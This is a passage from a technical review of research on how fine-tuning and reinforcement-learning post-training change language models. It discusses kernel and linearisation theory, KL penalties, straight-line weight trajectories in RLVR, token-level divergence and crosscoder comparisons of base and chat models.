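These criteria are lenient. Up to half of the improvement could come from outside the linear approximation, and a relative distance just under 2 would mean that a typical kernel entry had changed by nearly twice its original size. Almost every task passed the distance test, so the linearisation test decided most of the results. For the eight tasks that passed, the results show that a first-order model captures much of what fine-tuning did, but not that it captures nearly everything.

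The kernel's largest failure was on TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type. With 16 examples per class, the kernel reached 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%; with 64, they reached 77.8% and 93.2%. Kernel behaviour was also consistently absent on MPQA, which involves classifying opinions, and on MNLI, SNLI and QNLI, which concern whether one sentence follows from or answers another. Malladi and colleagues attribute these failures to the prompts. The TREC prompt adds only a colon to the question, and the MNLI and SNLI prompts join two sentences with the word "Maybe", which produces ungrammatical text. The MPQA prompt suits complete sentences, but MPQA examples are often only a word or two long.

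The explanation that kernel behaviour arises when a model is already close to solving a task doesn't fit the sentence-pair tasks well. Before fine-tuning, the model did much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, yet the kernel solved neither well. The model was near chance on QNLI and on RTE, a similar task, but the kernel often succeeded there. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge the anomaly but don't explain it.

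The kernel solved the news-classification task AG News, but fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, did not show kernel behaviour on it. Malladi and colleagues suggest this is probably because they picked the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, which was large enough to take the model out of the kernel regime. Kernel behaviour therefore depends partly on the training settings, and developers who tune those settings for performance may leave the regime without noticing.

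The theory's account of Adam is also limited to early training. At that stage, Adam behaves roughly like a rule that moves every weight by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, and Malladi and colleagues derive a kernel for that rule. They cite concurrent work which found that, with large batches, no kernel can describe Adam in general, including late in training.

### Why low rank need not mean less learning

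LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and memory than full fine-tuning, keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Malladi and colleagues use the kernel to argue that this low-rank change can do more than make minor adjustments to the model. One thin matrix starts with random entries and the other with zeros, so their product is zero and the model is initially unchanged. At the first step, only the zero matrix has a nonzero gradient, which is a random projection of the gradient for the full weight matrix.

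By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections approximately preserve inner products if they keep enough dimensions. Since the kernel consists of inner products between gradients, LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, and in the kernel regime the two methods train the model in nearly the same way. They also reached similar accuracy on several tasks in the experiments. A low-rank weight change therefore isn't evidence that the model has learned less. The theorem applies only where full fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour, so it doesn't explain how LoRA performs on a task like TREC.

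### Forcing the model to stay near its start

If fine-tuning doesn't always stay in the kernel regime, one can try to keep it there. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add an L2 penalty, which charges for the squared distance between the current weights and the pre-trained ones. For a penalty of constant strength λ, they prove that after training time t

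‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2 · L · E · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ,

where L limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights and E is the pre-trained model's error on the training examples. Without the penalty the last factor becomes t, so the bound grows for as long as training goes on. With λ = 1 the factor never exceeds 1, whereas the unpenalised bound is already ten times as large at t = 10. The bound gives two separate reasons for a fine-tuned model to stay close to its start, a short run and a strong penalty.

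A second theorem bounds the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of its linearised version. The bound grows with the square of training time when there is no penalty and roughly in proportion to training time when the penalty is strong. So although the penalty caps how far the weights move, the guarantee that the network behaves linearly still weakens as training continues.

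Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the idea on RoBERTa-base with LoRA of rank 8. Their results for SST-2, each from a single snapshot of training, include the following:

| Penalty strength λ | Distance moved by the weights | Gap to the linearised model's outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
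| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

The weights move further as the penalty weakens, as the first theorem suggests. The gap to the linearised model grows as the penalty weakens to λ = 0.1, then shrinks when the penalty is removed. The unpenalised model therefore moved furthest but ended up closer to its linear approximation than the weakly penalised models did, so distance in weight space is evidently not the only thing that determines whether the approximation holds. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues read the results as support for their theory, which is fair for strong penalties but less so for weak ones.

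They also report the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its linearised counterpart, which is different from the drift from the base model. On SST-2 it ranges from 0.32 nats at λ = 50 to 0.58 at λ = 0.1. This is a large disagreement for a task with two possible answers, since raising an answer's probability from 50% to 90% corresponds to about 0.37 nats. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, it is lower, at 0.11 to 0.21.

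The kernel's eigenvalues before training were an unreliable predictor of accuracy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest (with a small constant added to both). Tasks with lower condition numbers tended to have higher accuracy. But when the researchers varied which weights to tune on SST-2, the condition number ranged from about 450 to 6,800, while accuracy ranged only from 82.7% to 83.6%. The relationship was similarly loose in two small generative models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M.

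The researchers say their linearity analysis covers only fine-tuning with the explicit L2 penalty. They believe, but don't prove, that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes has a similar restraint built in. RLHF and RLVR usually penalise KL divergence in the outputs, if they use a penalty at all.

### From distance in the weights to KL divergence

The two kinds of penalty are related, because KL divergence is approximately quadratic for small changes. If the weights move by a small step δ,

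KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = average of ∇ln p(y) ∇ln p(y)ᵀ,

where the average runs over the training prompts and over responses y from the model. F is the Fisher information matrix. There is no linear term because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0. The cost of a step is thus half the mean squared change that it makes, to first order, in the log-probabilities of the model's responses.

When an answer's probability rises from 50% to 60%, the approximation gives 0.0205 nats, close to the exact 0.0201. It fails badly when a rare response becomes common. For a rise from 0.1% to 70%, it gives about 0.03 nats instead of 4.2. Over a long response, the approximation may still work token by token if we average over text the trained model writes, since the change at each token can be small.

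An L2 penalty is the same for steps of equal size in any direction, whereas a KL penalty applies only to steps that change outputs on the training prompts. Suppose that x₂ is zero in every training example for the one-unit network above. Changing the second input weight then adds no KL divergence, although it alters the output on any later input where x₂ isn't zero. The bound that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove for the L2 penalty therefore doesn't carry over to RLHF or RLVR.

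Plain gradient descent has no reason to move along a direction that has no effect at all on the training prompts, because the reward has no slope there either. Directions with a small effect are a different matter. Take one in which a unit step changes the training outputs by ε, and let each unit of output change earn a reward of r. A step of length s earns εrs and costs ½βε²s². The best step is

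s = r / (βε),

which is 100 times as long for ε = 0.01 as for ε = 1. The penalty falls with the square of ε but the reward only in proportion to it, so the optimum lies further out along the directions that affect the training prompts least.

The best step also takes much longer to reach in a direction that only weakly affects the training prompts (small ε). The distance covered after time t is the best step multiplied by 1 − exp(−βε²t). At t = 10/β, the direction with ε = 1 has nearly reached its optimum. The direction with ε = 0.01 has covered only 0.1% of the way, but its optimum is 100 times farther away, so it has moved a tenth as far as the other. Within this approximation, the KL penalty limits movement in directions that strongly affect the training prompts, while a short run limits movement in those that affect them weakly. A long run under a tight KL penalty could therefore change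 behaviour on other prompts considerably while incurring little KL penalty. Adam makes this more likely, since early in training it moves weights with small gradients about as fast as weights with large ones.

### How a reinforcement learning update spreads

The kernel can also describe a single update, even if it changes from one step to the next. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, applies it to KL-penalised reinforcement learning. A language model turns a context into a list of last-layer activations, φ, and multiplies them by a matrix W, the classifier, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts. The representation component is the inner product φ·φ′ of the activations for two contexts and comes from changes to W. The gradient component comes from changes to all the earlier layers.

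Suppose the model samples token y in a training context, where it gives each token v the probability π(v), and the response earns a positive reward. Through the representation component, the scores in any other context change in proportion to

(φ·φ′) × (1 − π(y)) for the sampled token, and −(φ·φ′) × π(v) for every other token v.

If φ·φ′ is positive, the sampled token gains the most, whatever the other context is about. Tomihari found that the activations for different contexts tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Even the lowest values were positive. The representation component therefore barely distinguishes between contexts. Since the model samples its likely tokens most often, Tomihari concludes that this component tends to reinforce existing preferences and make the output less diverse.

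If every response earned the same reward, however, the pushes would cancel on average. With two tokens at 80% and 20%, the first gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 the fifth time, for an average change of zero. The distribution therefore sharpens systematically only if the rewards favour responses that were already likely, or if chance leaves the pushes unbalanced when there are few samples.

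Penalising a response can also sharpen the distribution. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, a unit push against the last one lowers its score by 0.99 and raises the scores of the others by 0.70 and 0.29. The new probabilities are about 78%, 21.5% and 0.2%, so the middle token loses a quarter of its probability even though it was not penalised. Ren (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that analyses SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning step by step in this way.

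Tomihari fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on demonstrations, then trained it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using scores from an existing reward model. The entropy of the response's first token fell throughout the GRPO run, and the responses became more alike in meaning and style. When Tomihari drew several responses per prompt and kept the best, the GRPO-trained model's advantage over the demonstration-tuned model shrank as the number of draws grew. Some of the gain in reward therefore came from concentrating on responses that the demonstration-tuned model could already produce.

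Tomihari also reports a contrary result from a variant that began by training only the classifier W, with all other weights frozen. This stage, which strictly reweights existing last-layer activations, produced little gain in reward. Most of the gain appeared once the earlier layers could change too. Changes to the output layer alone therefore don't explain the improvement in this setting, though the earlier layers may only have amplified features that they already computed.

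Tomihari's equations use the kernel at the current step, so they hold whether or not the kernel stays fixed. For the same reason, the paper doesn't show that reinforcement learning happens in the kernel regime.

### Larger models

Several papers check parts of the theory on models with more than a billion parameters, mostly because a linear approximation lets them predict the results of fine-tuning without running it. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measures the error of the first-order expansion on four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. On SST-2, the error was about 0.008 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B, and below 0.001 for the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models. On the Coin flip dataset, errors were below 0.01. The lower errors in the larger models are consistent with width promoting kernel behaviour,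 but the four models also differ in their training.

Small errors in the expansion don't guarantee good predictions about fine-tuning. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) uses linearisation to estimate how well Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters would perform after training on different combinations of datasets. The estimates correlated with the true results at up to 0.6, which leaves more than 60% of the variance unexplained, though other shortcuts in the method may account for some of that. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) found that linearisation held across twelve language models, but only after each had been fine-tuned on all the tasks together. Because the approximation started from models that had already learned the tasks, its success is less informative about what fine-tuning can add to a base model.

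*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) examines the kernel itself and reports that it grows or shrinks during fine-tuning but hardly changes direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the kernel matrices before and after. The paper interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning primarily amplifies feature directions that were already present. This is the most direct evidence for the amplification view in this literature.

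But a kernel can gain a new pattern during training and still have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its initial state. Suppose the initial kernel has a single pattern with eigenvalue 10, and training adds an entirely new one with eigenvalue 1. The cosine similarity between the kernels before and after training is 10/√101, or 0.995. The measure is insensitive to smaller patterns when one shared pattern dominates the kernel, which seems plausible given how similar Tomihari found the activations to be across contexts. The smaller patterns may be the ones that matter for a rare skill.

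### Theories in which fine-tuning learns features

Width alone doesn't put a network in the kernel regime. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that under some ways of scaling the initial weights and the learning rate with width, even an infinitely wide network learns features. In the kernel regime, the first training step changes the output in proportion to the learning rate. Under these scalings, the change also includes a term that depends on the cube of the learning rate and doesn't vanish as the width grows.

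Exact results covering both pre-training and fine-tuning exist mostly for highly simplified networks. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* studies diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate passes through its own chain of weights. It finds four regimes of fine-tuning, which differ in how far the network can reuse its features and learn new ones. A smaller initial scale in the earlier layers lets the network both reuse and refine its pre-trained features, which helps when the new task relies on a subset of them. How much a network can learn in fine-tuning therefore depends on its initialisation before pre-training, as well as on the length of the fine-tuning run.

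*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) shows how pre-training can limit what fine-tuning learns. When an infinitely wide two-layer linear network learns features very strongly in pre-training, the kernel of its features collapses towards the single direction that the first task needed. If fine-tuning freezes those features and retrains only the output layer, it can learn nothing outside that direction, and performance on the second task suffers. Similarly, the linearised one-unit network could not learn x₂ when a started at zero, but the full network could because its hidden unit was able to change.

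None of the experiments above tracks the kernel through an RLHF or RLVR run on a generative model with more than a billion parameters. The direct tests of both conditions used a 125-million-parameter model that fills in blanks, trained on a few dozen to a few hundred examples, and the tests on larger models covered only parts of the theory. The nearly straight paths that weights follow in some RLVR runs don't show that the theory holds, because gradients can change a great deal along a straight path. A decisive test would compare the trained model with its linearised version on long responses to problems that the base model rarely solves. It would also have to check the gradients at several points in the run, on prompts both inside and outside the training set.

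## Measurements inside fine-tuned models: weights and features

Theory doesn't settle whether ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's features, so researchers have measured trained models directly. Some track how each weight changes during training. Others compare next-token probabilities before and after training, or search the activations for features the original model lacked. Weights are the easiest of these to record but the hardest to interpret, because a single weight has no meaning apart from the rest of the network.

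### Straight paths through weight space

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, examined 13 training runs. Twelve were RLVR runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, and one was a supervised run for comparison. The settings they report for the RLVR runs include no KL penalty. For each weight that changed, they fitted a straight line to its values at successive checkpoints against the step number and computed R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

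In all twelve RLVR runs, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87, and 70% to 82% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. In the supervised run, the median was 0.43, and only 26% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. It's hard to know how much of this difference comes from the type of training, because the configuration table lists a different starting model for the supervised run and a learning rate a thousand times higher than in most of the RLVR runs. A weight that moves quickly and then levels off also gets a low R², even if it moved in a single direction.

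An R² of 0.8 also allows a weight's path to be quite crooked. A weight that takes purely random steps, with no drift, gives an R² of about 0.44 on average, however long the run. To reach 0.8, a weight needs a steady drift only about one and a half times as large as its random wandering over the whole run. The RLVR results do show a real drift, but individual steps are almost pure noise. Wang and colleagues report that single-step gradients have a correlation below 0.03 with the direction in which the weights end up moving.

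The outputs drift in a similar way. Wang and colleagues had the starting model write 64 solutions for each of a set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then measured the probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token in these same solutions. The median R² for the log-probabilities was between 0.73 and 0.84. Words that steer an argument, such as "wait" and "but", became steadily more probable, while the probabilities of many tokens in routine calculations hardly changed.

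### Predicting a model without training it

If the weights really do move in a straight line, one should be able to skip part of the training. Wang and colleagues took the weights at two checkpoints and extended the line between them:

W(t′) = W(t₀) + β [ W(t₁) − W(t₀) ], with β above 1.

Models extrapolated from the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300 improved on AIME 2024 until about step 900 and then got worse, presumably because small errors in the slope grow with distance. Alternating short stretches of real training with extrapolation reduced this problem. With 20 real steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, the model exceeded 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, whereas standard training needed about 1,100.

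They also extrapolated the outputs, using two checkpoints' scores for each possible next token. This raised average accuracy on four mathematics and coding benchmarks to 46.7%, from 44.8% for the trained model. The result is the same kind of mixture of two checkpoints that Liu and colleagues used to imitate a weaker KL penalty. So exaggerating a change that earlier training had already made could reproduce much of what later training contributed.

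This is decent evidence that the later part of these runs brought no new stage of learning, but it doesn't cover what happened before the second checkpoint. Wang and colleagues advise placing the first checkpoint 20% to 30% of the way through the training budget, to avoid an unstable early phase. In brief fine-tuning, that phase may be most of the run. Du and colleagues found that most of the strengthening they tracked happened within the first 50 steps. The extrapolation tests also measured average accuracy, which can rise without the model solving any problem it couldn't solve before.

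### Why a straight path doesn't establish the kernel regime

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem that connects their results to kernel theory. Let v be the average gradient of the log-probability of a successful response, measured at the start of training, and let p be the current success rate. The gradient that GRPO follows then stays close to

√(p / (1 − p)) · v,

with an error that grows as the weights move away from their starting values. The factor in front runs only from 0.5 to 2 as p goes from 20% to 80%. Each update therefore points in roughly the same direction, and the weights follow a nearly straight path.

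But the theorem assumes that training stays in the kernel regime. Wang and colleagues support this assumption by citing Malladi and colleagues, who tested a much smaller model on classification tasks. So the theorem gives one way a straight path could arise, but it doesn't let us infer from a straight path that the gradients stayed fixed.

The inference fails for the one-unit network f(x) = a(w·x). Suppose the output weight a and the weight on x₂ both start at zero and grow at the same constant rate. A straight line fitted to either weight over time then has an R² of exactly 1. But the network's response to x₂ is the product of the two weights, so it grows with the square of time, and the gradient with respect to the weight on x₂ rises from zero. The network is therefore learning features while its weights move in a straight line. Even the output would pass the test, since a straight line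 fitted to t² between 0 and 1 has an R² of 0.94.

Wang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that small updates do not explain the linearity. Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold made training unstable and cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 32%, but the median R² stayed at 0.84. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent gave an R² of 0.81, and training a Qwen3-8B model without a preliminary supervised stage gave 0.87.

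They attribute the linearity to noise instead. In RLVR every token in a response gets the same credit, whether or not it helped, so only patterns that occur in many successful responses remain after averaging. To test this, they added noise to supervised training by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell again when they added too much noise. This partly supports the explanation, but 0.58 is still well below the R² they found in RLVR.

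The evidence for first-order behaviour inside the layers is somewhat better. When a layer's weights and its input both change, the output changes by the sum of three terms: the old weights acting on the change in input, the change in weights acting on the old input, and the product of the two changes. In the layer that Wang and colleagues examined, the product was negligible and the first term accounted for most of the difference. This suggests that later layers mostly apply the same function as before to inputs that earlier layers have shifted slightly. However, the measurement covers only single layers, and small interactions may add up over a deep network.

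Wang and colleagues conclude that their findings give "rigorous mathematical support" to the view that RLVR only elicits. That seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from linearity, at least from linearity alone. A feature that is absent at step 0 and grows by the same amount at every step has an R² of 1, and so does an old feature amplified at a constant rate.

### Sparse, off-principal and rank-one updates

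Wang and colleagues summarise three other findings about the weights that also make RLVR look like a restricted kind of change. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that the updates fall largely within subnetworks that make up about 20% of the parameters. Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR moves the weights mainly away from their principal directions, the few that dominate. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest rank-one component of each weight matrix's update accounts for over 99% of the gain in reasoning.

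We can infer little about features from sparsity. A fifth of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model is still 300 million numbers, and in the one-unit network, changing one weight was enough to make the hidden unit respond to a new input.

A rank-one update is more restrictive. It has the form u·vᵀ, so it can only add one direction, u, to the layer's output, in proportion to how far the incoming activation extends along another direction, v. The update connects two existing features if, for example, v represents an arithmetic slip and u represents withdrawing a statement, but it introduces a new direction if the model never used u before. The rank limits how many such connections training can add to each matrix, but a model has many matrices, and the rank is the same whether the directions are old or new.

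If anything, the off-principal result is evidence against the simplest version of the amplification view, in which training strengthens whatever is already strongest in the weights. But weak directions in a weight matrix may also carry features the model learned in pre-training, so finding out which features changed requires looking at what the network computes.

### A few decisive tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared next-token probabilities in Qwen2.5-32B with those in two versions of it trained by RLVR. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and sets loose limits on each update. The other used SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. The paper measured the difference at each position in the trained models' own solutions to AIME problems, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that can't exceed ln 2.

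The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. At most positions in the text that the trained model wrote, its predictions were therefore almost the same as the base model's. DAPO has no penalty for changing predictions, so training can leave most of them nearly unchanged without one. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed predictions at many more positions.

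The changes were largest on average near the start of a response, where the model commits to an approach. Most of the positions with little change were numerals and operators, which fits what Wang and colleagues saw in routine calculations. SimpleRL mostly altered predictions the base model was already uncertain about, while DAPO also overturned some confident ones.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether these few positions account for the improvement. They let the base model write a solution, but wherever the two models disagreed by more than a threshold, they drew the next token from the trained model. With SimpleRL, replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, or fewer than 40 per response, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to the trained model's 25%. On AIME 2025, an average of 13 replacements raised accuracy from about 5% to over 14%, slightly better than the trained model alone.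 When they reversed the roles, so that the trained model wrote the solution and the base model supplied fewer than 30 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell back to about 8%. Reproducing DAPO's larger gains required more replacements, though still a small share of the text.

The base model wrote over 96% of each solution, which is strong evidence that SimpleRL didn't have to teach it arithmetic or algebra. It is weaker evidence about the decisions at the decisive points, because the trained model chose both where to step in and what to write. The base model received only the finished tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model made those choices with old features or new ones.

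Meng and colleagues also report that at the decisive positions, training mainly moves probability among tokens that were already candidates. This can still make a solution likely enough to sample in practice, because a chain of individually plausible choices can be very improbable as a whole, as in the ten-step proof.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

To look for new features, researchers need to match the features of one model with those of another. A crosscoder does this by learning a single dictionary of features from both models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

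Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder receives their activations at the same middle layer. Its encoder turns each pair of activations into one list of 73,728 numbers, of which only about 100 are above zero for a typical token. Each entry in the list, called a latent, has two directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model. To reconstruct the base model's activation, the crosscoder multiplies each latent's value by its base direction and adds the results. It reconstructs the chat model's activation using the same values with the chat directions. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make both reconstructions accurate while keeping few latents active.

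If both models use a feature, both of its directions should have a substantial length. If only the chat model uses it, the base direction should shrink towards zero, because it would add nothing useful to the reconstruction. The usual measure is

Δ = ½ [ 1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) ],

where d_chat and d_base are the two directions. A feature that is equally strong in both models has Δ = 0.5. One with a chat direction of length 1 and a base direction of length 0.05 has Δ = 0.975. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9.

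### How the sparsity penalty creates false novelties

The first crosscoders used an L1 penalty to keep few latents active. The penalty for each latent is its value times the combined length of its two directions. Minder and colleagues found two ways this penalty makes a shared feature look new.

In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the feature is present in the base model but weaker there. A simplified case shows the effect. Let c be the true strength of the feature in one model, let d be the length of the direction that the crosscoder learns, and suppose training minimises

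½ (c − d)² + μd,

where μ is the price of length. The best choice is d = c − μ, or zero if c is smaller than μ. With μ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.9. If its strength in the base model is 0.08, it gets no direction there at all, and Δ comes out as 1. What was really a strengthened feature now looks like a new one.

The other, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty depends only on total length. One latent with two directions of length 1 incurs the same penalty as two latents with one such direction each. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared feature into a "chat-only" latent and a "base-only" twin without increasing the penalty. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs whose directions were nearly parallel. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes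 represent a concept the same way but use it in different contexts.

To check for false novelties, they find the multiple of a latent's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model, and divide the first multiple by the second. The ratio should be near 0 for a feature that the base model lacks and near 1 for one that both models share. They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the most active latents in each batch of text and does not penalise length. A split feature takes up two of the kept latents instead of one, so this rule discourages splitting.

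The table gives the number of latents that appeared only in the fine-tuned model, with the number that failed the check (a ratio above 0.6) in brackets.

| Fine-tuned model | Starting model | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | base model | 3,176 (2,132) | 134 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | base model | 2,442 (1,210) | 97 (13) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | base model | 1,844 (1,071) | 17 (2) |
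| Gemma 2 2B, medical | chat model | 246 (235) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning by reinforcement learning | distilled reasoning model | 59 (58) | 0 |

With the L1 penalty, between half and nearly all of the latents that appeared new were false positives. With BatchTopK, 133 of more than 73,000 latents still appeared new in the chat version of Gemma after checking.

The reasoning model is the most relevant case here because its reinforcement learning was unusually long. The title of its paper claims that such training "expands reasoning boundaries", but BatchTopK found no latent that belonged to the trained model alone, and only 22 under a looser criterion, a ratio below 0.6. Since the starting model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, the comparison can't show what reinforcement learning would add to a model fresh from pre-training.

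### What the chat-only features do

Many of the surviving latents in Gemma have a clear meaning. One is active when a user asks for harmful instructions, another when a user states something false, and another when a user asks the model about its own experiences. Others track how long an answer the user wants. When Minder and colleagues strengthened the latent for harmful requests while the chat model responded to a question about making cheese, the model declined to give instructions on the grounds that cheese-making requires specific knowledge and safety precautions.

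To measure how much these features matter, the researchers took the base model's activations, added the chat-model contributions of selected latents, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and computed the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Adding the contributions of the more chat-specific half of 3,176 BatchTopK latents cut the divergence over the first few tokens of a response by 50%, compared with 6% for the less chat-specific half. So the features that look new produce much of the early difference between the models.

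About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When Minder and colleagues transplanted the chat model's activations at those markers alone, they recovered about as much of its behaviour as they had with the chat-specific latents. Some of the novelty may therefore come from the chat format. Ordinary text rarely contains such markers, and a chat model can use them to store information it has computed about a request.

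Minder and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that has become active in different places. For example, the base model may well have a direction for harmful requests that is active on news stories about crime. If chat training makes that direction active on a marker at the end of a question, the crosscoder may show it as a new feature. Earlier work mostly supported this kind of reuse. Minder and colleagues cite, among other evidence, Prakash and colleagues' 2024 study of entity tracking, which they take to show that fine-tuning enhances existing circuits. They consider the overall evidence for reuse suggestive but not conclusive.

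### Ten narrowly fine-tuned models

Unlike long, varied chat training, narrow fine-tuning (on a single false fact, for example) changes the activations so little that a standard crosscoder tends to miss the change and uses its limited latents for features that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) modifies the method to correct for this. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that differ between the models and trains those latents to predict the difference between the two models' activations. It also includes text written by each model, so that the effects of fine-tuning show up more often.

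They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they selected the three latents most specific to it and added or subtracted their directions as the model wrote. In all ten models, at least one of the three controlled the trained behaviour, whereas the earlier crosscoders they tried succeeded on six at most. As a control, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. No latent stood out, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

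The most informative experiments added these directions to the original model, from before the narrow fine-tuning. This model had usually already been trained to follow instructions, so it wasn't strictly a base model. One direction came from a model that had learned false claims about baking. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but adding the direction made it endorse the claim. Similarly, a direction from models trained on risky financial advice and other bad advice made the original models give harmful answers that they didn't otherwise give.

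Kassem and colleagues conclude that the harmful direction corresponds to a capability that was already present but normally inactive. The experiment supports this only in part. It shows that the original model's later layers already turn that direction into harmful answers, so fine-tuning didn't need to add that step. But it doesn't show that the original model ever produces the direction by itself, so fine-tuning may have taught it to.

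The method worked less cleanly on a model that had learned to prefer cats from training on sequences of numbers. Adding the direction to the original model brought out affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. The original model seems to have had a broad representation of liking animals, and the narrower preference depended on something else that fine-tuning had changed. This looks more like the refinement of an existing feature than pure amplification or the addition of a wholly new one.

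### Preference training with the old features only

Another way to test whether training needs new features is to prevent it from adding any. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma 2 chat models and allowed training to act only through the features in an existing sparse autoencoder at one layer. A small added network, the adapter, read the activation at each token and determined which features to strengthen or suppress. They trained the adapter on comparisons between responses, in the style of human preference data, using a method that has no reference model and therefore no KL penalty.

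The old features were sufficient when judged by the training objective alone. On the 2-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning reduced the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.19, and the adapter reduced it to 2.58, or 92% as much. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the adapter reached 2.46, lower than the 2.74 of a fully fine-tuned version.

The resulting models differed in mathematical ability, however. The larger model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 75.7% to zero with the adapter but rose to 77.8% with full fine-tuning. The smaller model lost most of its mathematical ability under both methods. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the features useful for fitting the preference data were entangled with those needed for mathematics. Full fine-tuning avoided this problem in the larger model, but steering at a single layer didn't.

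Their analysis also shows which features mattered most. When they switched off the adapter's changes to features of style and formatting, the smaller model's loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off its changes to features for honesty, safety and ethics raised the loss only to 2.63. On this dataset, then, much of what preference training rewarded was presentation, and a model needs few, if any, new concepts to use more lists and headings.

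The adapter can add only feature directions that are already in the dictionary, but it learns when to add them. It could, for instance, learn to detect a combination of circumstances that no existing feature represents, and respond by strengthening a feature for caution. The experiment therefore shows that existing features are enough for what the adapter adds, but it doesn't show whether training needs new ways of recognising when to add them.

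### What a dictionary can miss

All of these feature counts depend on the dictionary, because they miss any feature it fails to reconstruct. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder accounted for about 88% of the variance in the activations, but over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct carried slightly more of the difference between the models than the part it did reconstruct.

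The design of crosscoders also favours shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a latent that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. The crosscoder will learn this latent rather than one that reduces the error by 1.0 in a single model, even though the second is more important to that model. When they removed this bias, the crosscoder produced more apparently chat-only latents, but most of the additional ones were shared features split in two.

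Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, measured this trade-off on artificial data, where they knew which concepts each model had. They built two simulated models out of 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. BatchTopK's count of zero for the reasoning model is therefore best read as a low estimate, and the higher counts from methods more sensitive to differences probably include some false positives.

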